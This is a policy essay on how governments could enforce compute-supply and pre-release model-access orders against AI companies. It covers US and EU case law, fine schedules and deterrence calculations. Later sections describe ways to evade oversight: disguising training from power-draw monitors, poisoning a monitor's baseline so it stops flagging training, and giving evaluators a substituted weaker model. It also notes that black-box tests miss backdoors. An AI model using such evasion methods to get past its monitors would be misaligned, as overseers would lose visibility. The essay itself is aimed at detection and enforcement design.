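An AI company would have a reasonable argument under *Ex parte Young*, because whether a model hid its actions from a monitoring system can be at least as hard to establish as whether a railroad fare is fair. The government would argue that the AI Kill Switch Act provides enough protection, since it allows a direct appeal and would require the Secretary to consider a company's good-faith efforts to comply when setting a penalty. The company could reply that efforts to comply are different from good reasons to refuse, and that good faith under the bill can reduce a penalty but does not rule one out. Congress could resolve the dispute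 by adding the "sufficient cause" defence that led courts to uphold the EPA's orders.

The argument is stronger against an export-control letter. Congress exempted export controls from the court-review provisions that the Sacketts used, so a developer would have to argue that the letter violated the Constitution or exceeded the Commerce Department's powers. If it disobeyed in the meantime, its executives would risk 20 years in prison, and each foreign customer might count as a separate violation. The government could answer that the developer can bring those claims while obeying the letter, and that only wilful violations are crimes. By contrast, the Defense Production Act exempts agencies from the usual rulemaking procedures but leaves ordinary court review in place.

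The modern Supreme Court has been reluctant to extend *Ex parte Young*. In 2021, Texas banned most abortions after about six weeks and left enforcement to private citizens, who could sue for at least $10,000 per abortion. Clinics argued that almost nobody would risk that much to test the law, but their challenge failed because no state official enforced the law. An AI company challenging a government order would not have this problem, since an official has to sign the order.

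### Agency fines and the right to a jury

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court stopped the Securities and Exchange Commission from fining people for fraud in its own hearings. The Court first asked whether the agency's claim was the kind that courts of law traditionally heard, and decided that a claim seeking a penalty meant to punish almost always is. It then asked whether the claim fell within an exception for "public rights", which covers areas such as immigration and foreign commerce, and decided that fraud did not. But the Court did not overturn *Atlas Roofing*, a 1977 decision that lets an agency impose fines for breaches of detailed workplace safety rules.

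The Supreme Court's 2026 decision on telephone companies showed that a company that pays a penalty under protest may not get its money back. The Federal Communications Commission had penalised AT&T $57 million and Verizon $47 million for mishandling customers' location data. Both paid and then appealed, arguing that they were entitled to a jury. The Court said the penalties were not binding, so the companies could have refused to pay and waited for a jury trial. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) reports that the Court declined to address their request for a refund. Justice Clarence Thomas, the only dissenter, would have returned the money because the companies had believed in good faith that they had to pay.

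A company should therefore check whether a penalty notice is binding before it pays. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), a brief in the case listed at least eleven other federal laws with similar procedures. The ruling concerned penalties, so it does not let a developer ignore an order to take a model offline.

Lower courts disagree about how broadly *Jarkesy* applies. The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) contrasts several cases. In one, an appeals court let the aviation regulator fine a paint company for shipping hazardous goods, because the rules were as technical as those in *Atlas Roofing*. In another, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, stopped the health department from fining a seller of unauthorised vapes, partly because English courts had long heard claims over bad food and wine.

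In March 2026, the Fifth Circuit went further, holding that the FTC needed a judge to order the tax software company Intuit to stop advertising its products as free, even though the agency's order imposed no penalty. The court reasoned that false advertising resembles fraud. If other courts applied this reasoning to AI, an agency might need a judge to issue an order as well as to punish disobedience. But a duty to shut down a malfunctioning model looks much less like an old common-law claim than a duty not to deceive customers does.

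The Supreme Court heard a case on the public-rights exception on 10 November 2026. The Labor Department had fined a New Jersey farm, Sun Valley Orchards, half a million dollars over its treatment of migrant workers, and a lower court had ruled that only a federal court could impose the fine. KJZZ's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts seemed to think the government was stretching its powers. Sarah Harris, arguing for the government, said that sending every penalty to court would be "catastrophic" because agencies could not afford to enforce many laws.

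The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit*, written before the hearing, interprets the telephone ruling as a sign that the Court does not want *Jarkesy* to dismantle agency enforcement. Its writer works for a legal group that supported the Commission in that case, and Roberts's questions in November weigh against that interpretation.

The *Jarkesy* ruling could decide whether the Homeland Security Secretary may assess penalties under the AI Kill Switch Act. The government could compare the duty to shut down a model with workplace safety rules, since Congress would be creating a new duty, as it did with those rules. A company could answer that many of the incidents that trigger an order, such as $100 million of damage, resemble those behind ordinary negligence claims. For export controls, the government can rely on the exception for foreign commerce, although Miller & Chevalier's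 *Trade Compliance Flash* warned that *Jarkesy* might limit those penalties too. A developer could argue that showing model weights to a foreign colleague in San Francisco is not foreign commerce.

A right to a jury would delay these penalties but not necessarily reduce them. Congress could copy the telephone law and let the Secretary propose a penalty that becomes binding only after a trial. Each day of disobedience before the trial could still count toward the penalty, so a company that lost after a year could face the full $7.3 billion.

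### When a fine is excessive

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "excessive fines". The Supreme Court first struck down a penalty under this clause in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave Los Angeles with $357,144 in cash without declaring it, and the government wanted to keep the full amount. The money was lawful and he was free to take it abroad, so his only crime was failing to report it.

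The Court held, by five votes to four, that a penalty is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence, and that this one was. The majority noted that the only harm was that the government lacked some information, that the maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines was $5,000, and that Bajakajian was not a money launderer or a drug trafficker, the people Congress mainly had in mind.

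In 1989, the Court expressly left open whether the clause protects corporations. Lower courts have often assumed or held that it does. The Colorado Supreme Court held so in 2019, in a case about a Denver motel operator whose daily fines for lacking workers' compensation insurance had reached $841,200. But it also held that judges should compare each day's fine with that day's violation rather than consider the total. Under that approach, an AI company fined $20 million a day would have to show that this amount was grossly disproportionate to one day of defiance, and could not rely on the year's total of $7.3 billion.

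That would be difficult if the model was dangerous. Judges also defer heavily to maximums set by Congress. In 2021, a federal appeals court upheld a judgment of nearly $1.2 million against a Florida medical practice for 214 false Medicare claims that had cost the government $755.54. The judgment was more than 1,500 times the loss, but the court gave weight to the minimum penalty Congress had set for each claim. The clause would be more useful against the most aggressive ways of counting export violations. Courts would surely strike down a $37 trillion fine for nineteen days of disobedience, and they might also strike down a much smaller fine against a company that lost some operating records but had switched its model off on time.

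Judges have also limited coercive fines. In 1988, a federal judge fined the city of Yonkers, New York, for refusing to carry out a housing desegregation plan. The fine started at $100 and doubled daily, so the total would have passed $200 million on the 21st day. An appeals court capped it at $1 million a day. The government can argue that such fines need no fixed limit because a company can stop them at any time by obeying, but that argument fails if the company is unable to obey.

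European law protects companies more than American law does. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bars penalties that are disproportionate to the offence, even if not grossly so, and judges routinely apply this rule to companies. If the European Commission fined a company with €50 billion in turnover the maximum of €1.5 billion for sending documents two weeks late, the EU courts would probably reduce the fine. An American judge might let it stand after finding that the legislature had authorised the sum.

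The European test also applies to the order itself. The Commission must choose a measure that can achieve its aim and is no more burdensome than necessary, so a developer could object to handing over its weights if testing the model through an ordinary connection would answer the same questions. The Commission's best reply would be that some tests cannot be run without the weights. Appealing a fine does not automatically suspend it, but the company can usually give the Commission a bank guarantee instead of paying immediately.

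### Compensation for compelled use

The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. If officials took 10,000 AI chips for 90 days and similar chips rented for $3 an hour each, the rent would come to $64.8 million. The owner might be able to claim more. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, for more than three years. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner was entitled to compensation for lost customers as well as for the use of the building and machines.

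Customers would probably receive no compensation. In 1918, Omnia had a contract to buy cheap steel plate, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for the year. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing because it had taken the steel, not Omnia's contract. A start-up that lost its reserved chips to a compute order would be in the same position.

A claim for compensation rarely stops an order, because the owner can sue for the money afterwards. It mainly decides who bears the cost.

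Companies have a weaker claim to compensation when the government orders a shutdown without using their property. In 1942, officials closed most American gold mines so that miners would move to mining metals needed for the war. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the owners were not entitled to compensation, because the government had not occupied or used the mines. A developer could argue that a permanent ban destroys a model's whole value, but the Court has warned that owners of commercial goods, unlike landowners, should expect that new regulation may make their property worthless.

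An order to hand over model weights falls between these cases. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned pesticide research, the Court recognised trade secrets as property and held that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed data it had promised to keep confidential. But Monsanto had no claim for data it had submitted knowing the agency might disclose it, because it had received permission to sell its pesticides in return. Congress could likewise make access to the weights a condition of releasing an AI model, though this would work less well for a model the developer did not intend to release.

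### Retraining and free speech

A company that wins compensation still has to obey the order, but a successful First Amendment claim could block it. Such a claim is most plausible against an order to retrain a model, like the one Anthropic might have faced in February 2026. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites with a message she rejected. Anthropic could argue that an order to train Claude to help with mass surveillance would likewise compel it to express values it rejects.

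Rozenshtein points to *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Court recognised some algorithmic selection of social media posts as protected expression, although several justices doubted how far this protection extends. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves the decisions to an AI model. The same doubt applies to a developer like Anthropic, because nobody there reads most of Claude's answers before users do, whereas the web designer would have made each site herself.

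The government could also argue that it wants a working tool, not a statement of Anthropic's beliefs. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court let Congress withhold funding from universities whose law schools excluded military recruiters, because hosting a recruiter does not signal agreement with the military. If only officials used the retrained model, few people would mistake its answers for Anthropic's opinions. But the web designer objected to creating the work at all, regardless of who might see it. A court would therefore have to decide whether training a model is more like writing a message or building a machine.

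The speech claim is much weaker against other orders. Neither renting out chips nor letting officials test an unmodified model conveys a particular message. A shutdown order restricts what users can read, but in January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and accepted the government's national security reasons.

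## Applying the tools to a compute order and a model-access order

If an order survives every legal challenge, whether the company obeys depends on what it would gain by refusing. A company that defies a compute order and keeps its chips earns a little more from them every day, while a developer that defies an access order and keeps evaluators away from a new model gets most of what it wants on the day it releases the model. No later penalty can restore the chance to test the model before release.

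### An order for 90 days of compute

A government orders a cloud company to hand over chips that earn it $5 million a day, for 90 days and without payment. At a rent of $3 an hour per chip, the order covers about 70,000 chips. Refusing is worth 90 × $5 million = $450 million to the company. If the company sees a 50% chance of a penalty and has nothing else at stake, only a penalty above $900 million deters it.

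| Penalty | Maximum over 90 days | Expected cost at 50% | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 criminal fine | $10,000 | $5,000 | No |
| $20 million a day | $1.8 billion | $900 million | Yes |
| 3% of turnover, company with $10 billion | $300 million | $150 million | No |
| 3% of turnover, company with $50 billion | $1.5 billion | $750 million | Yes |

Only the $10,000 fine, from the Defense Production Act, comes from a law that covers orders to supply compute. The daily rate comes from the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill about shutting down and restricting models. The 3% rate comes from the EU's AI Act, which does not let the European Commission make a company supply compute. A legislature would have to write either rate into a law on compute orders before that rate could deter anyone from disobeying one.

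The general US law on criminal fines also applies, and it allows a fine of up to twice the gross gain, or $900 million here. With a 50% chance of paying that fine, the company would only break even on average by refusing. Its executives would also risk up to a year in prison.

Paying for the chips would make the order much easier to enforce. If the government paid $4 million a day, refusing would be worth only $90 million in total, and even the company with $10 billion in turnover would obey to avoid an expected fine of $150 million. The rent would total $360 million, but in the United States the government would probably owe the company compensation anyway.

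### Changing the odds and the length of the order

A fixed fine deters only short disobedience. With a fine of F and a chance p of paying it, the company obeys only if the order is shorter than

p × F ÷ $5 million

days. Under a daily penalty, only the odds matter. At $20 million a day, the company obeys if p is above 25%, whether the order lasts a week or a year.

| Penalty | Longest order it enforces at 20% | At 50% | At 90% |
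|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 35 seconds | 86 seconds | Under 3 minutes |
| 3% of $10 billion | 12 days | 30 days | 54 days |
| 3% of $50 billion | 60 days | 150 days | 270 days |
| Twice the gain | None | Breaks even | Any length |
| $20 million a day | None | Any length | Any length |

A government that can impose only a fixed fine could issue several short orders instead of one long one. Six 15-day orders would expose the company with $10 billion in turnover to six fines of $300 million. If the company had a 50% chance of paying each fine, its expected fine for refusing each order would be $150 million, twice the $75 million it would gain by refusing. The company would almost certainly argue in court that the six refusals were a single violation.

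Once a penalty is large enough, officials gain more by raising the chance of a sanction than by raising the amount. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reaches this conclusion about Indian data protection law using an invented company that would save 100 million rupees a year by not complying. If sanctioned, the company would be fined 2.5 billion rupees and lose another 1 billion in reputation. A 2.9% chance of a sanction is therefore enough to make compliance cheaper, which leaves the regulator's ability to catch violators as its weak point.

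### Partial and concealed refusal

Few companies would openly refuse to hand over any chips. A company could instead deliver them late, supply fewer or older ones, or connect them so slowly that they were of little use. It could also hide its disobedience, for example by reporting working chips as faulty or claiming that customers had booked chips it was using to train its own next model.

Suppose the company withholds a fifth of the chips and gains $1 million a day. If it still risks the full penalty of $20 million a day, a 5% chance of paying is enough to deter it. If officials scale the penalty down to match the shortfall, it falls to $4 million a day and the necessary chance goes back up to 25%. Small shortfalls are harder to notice than large ones, so proportionate penalties would make partial refusal more attractive than open refusal. Officials may have little choice but to scale penalties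 this way, because European judges would require it and the AI Kill Switch Act directs the Homeland Security Secretary to consider how serious a violation was.

Officials can detect late, missing or slow chips by running a standard job on what they receive and timing it. If the company says it has no more chips to give, officials need to know what its other chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 technical ways to monitor and control AI chips. Cloud providers' billing records, rough power readings and on-site inspections are usable now, but billing records do not cover chips that a developer runs in its own data centre, and inspectors cannot be everywhere all the time. Chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and about four more years to spread widely.

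Auditors can combine these records in what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls compute accounting. They add up the declared work they have checked and compare it with what the chips could have done. A large gap suggests undeclared work, although it can have an innocent cause. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10^25 operations may have used 1.5 × 10^25, in which case an honest company would have left a third of the work undeclared. Belfield would also have inspectors check that what they find on site matches a data centre's usage reports.

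Usage data from the chips are weaker evidence because the company controls the reporting software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five seconds of readings, they could distinguish training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Disguising the training made it harder to detect but slowed it by 28% to 69%. If the value of the chips fell in the same proportion, a company that had to disguise its work would gain $1.5 million to $3.6 million a day instead of $5 million.

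A sensor can also check a company's account of what its chips are doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded the current one chip drew during declared work, then flagged anything that looked different. The method caught all 188 episodes of training slipped in between declared tasks, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

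That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate 70,000 chips would raise almost 8,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising alarms at once, which a large training run should cause. The company could also corrupt the baseline by secretly training a model while officials record what declared work looks like. The monitor can then learn to classify training as normal, with no sign that it has stopped working. Officials should therefore decide what runs on the chips during the recording, and afterwards run some training themselves to check that the monitor still detects it.

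Putting sensors on every chip would be a large project. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) estimate that accurate checks on all data-centre AI chips might take millions of devices, though one per server rack would be enough if officials accepted a larger margin of error. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a statistical test that needs only the power draw of a whole facility.

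Whistleblowers need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider programmes for them, along with staff interviews, the quickest kind of check to set up. Their strength depends on how many people know. If each of 100 employees who knew about the hidden chips had an independent 1% chance of reporting them, the chance that at least one did so would be

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%.

If only 20 people knew, it would be 18%. Employees' decisions are not really independent, because a company can choose loyal staff or frighten all its employees at once. Baker and colleagues also expect automation to reduce the number of people needed for AI development, and therefore the number who could report a violation.

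The length of the order matters again here, because a refusal is harder to hide for three months than for two weeks. Suppose the company has a 5% chance of exposure each week, and exposure leads to a penalty of $20 million for every day of the order. The chance of exposure is 49% over 13 weeks, above the 25% needed to deter, but only about 10% over two weeks. A company that expected no investigation afterwards would profit from secretly refusing any order lasting five weeks or less.

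### An order for access before a release

Governments mostly get access to unreleased models by asking for it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that in September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting Britain's AI Security Institute test it first, although the company had given access to similar American bodies. The British government had no way to penalize Anthropic for this.

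Suppose a developer plans to release a model in 15 days, and a government orders it to give evaluators 30 days of access first. Thirty days is the longest period of early access under the voluntary American framework, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for that much time in their release schedules. Obeying would delay the launch by 15 days. If the model would earn $20 million a day after costs, refusing would preserve $300 million. This assumes the developer never makes up the lost sales, which is plausible if a rival's next model is about to replace this one.

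Refusing also protects the developer's secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes companies' fear that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. If the developer estimates a 1% chance of a leak that would cost it $10 billion, avoiding the risk is worth another $100 million. Its total gain from refusing is then $400 million, slightly less than in the compute case.

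| Penalty | Maximum | Expected cost at 50% | Does it deter? | Could it arrive within 15 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 criminal fine | $10,000 | $5,000 | No | No |
| $20 million a day until release | $300 million | $150 million | No | No |
| 3% of $10 billion | $300 million | $150 million | No | No |
| 3% of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | $750 million | Yes | No |

For the company with $50 billion in turnover, the daily penalty was the strongest threat in the compute case, with an expected cost of $900 million. In the model-access case, it is much weaker than the turnover-based fine, because the company can argue that its refusal ended when it released the model and pre-release access became impossible. Even if the law kept the penalty running until evaluators got access, the company could give it to them the day after launch. It would still keep its $300 million in early sales, at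 an expected cost of about $150 million.

The turnover-based fine has limits too. At 50%, it deters the larger company only if testing delays the launch by 32 days or less. At 20%, the limit is 10 days. For the company with $10 billion in turnover, the limit is two and a half days even at 50%. A slow appeal weakens deterrence further. If the larger company can earn 10% a year on its money and the fine carries no interest, a fine it expects to pay more than about six and a half years later no longer deters it.

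Suppose the developer expects to win on appeal, or miscalculates, and releases the model anyway. A fine might deter it next time, but people are already using a model that nobody outside the company has tested. The European Commission cannot impose a fine within 15 days even if it starts at once, because it must give the developer at least 21 days to reply.

An order that blocks the release, such as a temporary restraining order or an export-control letter, can arrive in time. Under a block, refusing access no longer brings the launch forward. Each extra day off the market costs the developer $20 million, so five extra days cost as much as it hoped to save by protecting its secrets. If it expects the block to last more than five days longer than the tests would, it does better to let the evaluators in.

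The government can also reduce what a developer loses by obeying. If evaluators worked alongside the developer's own testers and caused no delay, refusing would save the developer only the $100 million in protected secrets, and the fine on the smaller company would be enough to deter refusal. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests ways to reduce the risk to secrets as well. Evaluators can examine a model's internals through a controlled connection or at the developer's offices, so the weights never leave the developer's servers.

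### Access that is too shallow, too short or fake

A developer that does not want to refuse openly can offer less than the order demands. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access. With black-box access, evaluators can only question the model and read its answers. Grey-box access also lets them see some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word, and train the model further to bring out abilities that are normally hidden. White-box access gives them full access to its internal workings.

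These depths of access let evaluators learn different things. An evaluator who can only ask the model questions may be unable to tell whether it cannot help with an attack or merely refuses to, unless the developer also supplies a version not trained to refuse. Black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access may be enough for a minor update, and reserve white-box access mainly for models with a large jump in abilities or for cases where the release depends on the results.

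In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) suggests scoring each hour of testing by the level of access: 1.0 with full access to the model's weights, 0.7 with the ability to train the model further, 0.4 with a faster connection than ordinary users get, and 0.2 with ordinary questions and answers. If an order required 1,000 hours with full access and the developer allowed only questions, officials would get the equivalent of 200 hours of full access. Mehta calls these values illustrative. They may overstate the value of shallow access, since they imply that 5,000 hours of questions would be as good as 1,000 hours with the weights, and some problems may not show up in the answers at all.

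A developer can cut evaluators' time just as easily. The EU's code of practice for these models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators given three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A developer that wasted the first two weeks of a four-week evaluation could therefore destroy much more than half of its value.

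An order can prevent many of these arguments by defining access precisely. The EU's access rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under them, the Commission must specify the technical means of access, and it can ask to inspect and change the system's state while evaluators are using it. Evaluators can then log when they got access, what they could see and how fast the model answered, and the Commission can prove that each shortfall is a breach. The penalty for partial access still has to be substantial. A developer that lets evaluators question its model but withholds the weights might protect $100 million in secrets. For the larger company, a 50% chance of a fine at a tenth of the maximum would have an expected cost of only $75 million.

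Concealed disobedience is harder to prove. A developer could give evaluators a weaker model than the one it planned to release, or use the weaker one to answer only some of their questions. Customers of AI services have a similar problem when a provider secretly substitutes a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a 2025 study of that problem, found no software method that works reliably against a determined provider. The most robust solution, according to the study, is secure hardware that can certify which model is running, but providers would have to install it.

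*API-TAIL* (2026) tests for model substitution using only the text of the answers, even when the provider swaps the model for only some requests. The method is designed to falsely accuse an honest provider no more than 10% of the time. Suppose 5 developers in 100 cheat, and a test catches 90% of cheats and flags 10% of honest developers. On average, it would flag 4.5 cheats and 9.5 honest developers, so about two-thirds of its accusations would be false. A positive result is therefore a good reason to send inspectors, but a poor basis for a fine.

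Both studies also concern models that the auditor already knows, whereas evaluators of an unreleased model have nothing to compare it with. Officials could solve this by recording a digital fingerprint of the weights during the tests and checking it against the released model. Even a small update would change the fingerprint, and developers often improve a model in the last weeks before release, so the order would have to specify which changes the developer could make without a new test.

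Evaluators on site could watch staff load the model, and might hear from employees if something was wrong. For now, evaluators often work on the developer's terms. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess, and Reuters saw a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Under an access order, evaluators would report to the government, so a company could not use such a contract to keep their findings from officials. Even if a company obeyed fully, the results might not be useful, since researchers told NPR that tests often fail to predict how a model behaves in the real world.

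### Combining the tools

For an open refusal to supply compute, the best combination is a fast injunction with an escalating fine, but the starting amount matters a great deal. The government proposed fining Yahoo $250,000 a day, doubling every week. Under that schedule, with a 50% probability of paying, the expected daily cost would not exceed a gain of $5 million a day until the seventh week. The company could refuse for six weeks, gain $210 million, owe about $110 million and then hand over the chips, with almost half of the 90 days gone.

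If the judge instead started at $12 million a day, the expected fine would exceed the gain from the first day onward. Even if the company thought it had only a 20% chance of having to pay, the doubling fine would overtake its gain in the third week, while a constant fine of $20 million a day never would. If fines failed, the judge could jail the executives responsible or have someone else connect the chips at the company's expense.

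An injunction is little use against a refusal that nobody has noticed. A law could require a named executive to certify, under threat of prosecution, that the company had supplied every available chip, and could pay a reward to employees who exposed a false certificate. If 50 people knew the truth and the reward raised each one's chance of reporting it from 1% to 3%, the chance of exposure would rise from about 40% to 78%. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary subpoena documents and question people under oath.

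The law should penalise obstruction as heavily as the violation it might be hiding. Otherwise, a company facing a large penalty for withholding chips could lock out the inspectors and accept the smaller penalty for obstruction. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could make the refusal itself a violation.

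Exclusion from government contracts can make up for a fine that is too small. In the compute case, the company with $10 billion in turnover faced a maximum fine of $300 million, and at 50% it would obey only if it had more than $900 million at risk. The threat of losing another $600 million in profit from government contracts would make up the difference. If a company sells nothing to the government, officials would have to threaten the $600 million loss another way, probably with a daily penalty.

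An order for model access before a release should block the launch until the tests are complete, backed by contempt fines or prison if the developer launches anyway. It should also set a deadline for the evaluators. Without one, officials could keep a safe model off the market by testing it slowly, and the developer would have more to gain by defying the block. If the developer can release the model after 30 days unless a judge grants more time, it has a reason to help the evaluators start immediately.

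Blocking a model's release gives officials no leverage over a developer that never intended to sell it and uses it, for example, to speed up its own research. Mehta points out that companies often use their most capable models internally before anyone outside sees them, and that such use is among the least regulated. To get evaluators access to such a model, a judge would have to fine the developer for each day it kept them out, or forbid it to use the model until they had finished. Officials would first have to learn that the model existed, mainly from the developer's own reports and its employees.
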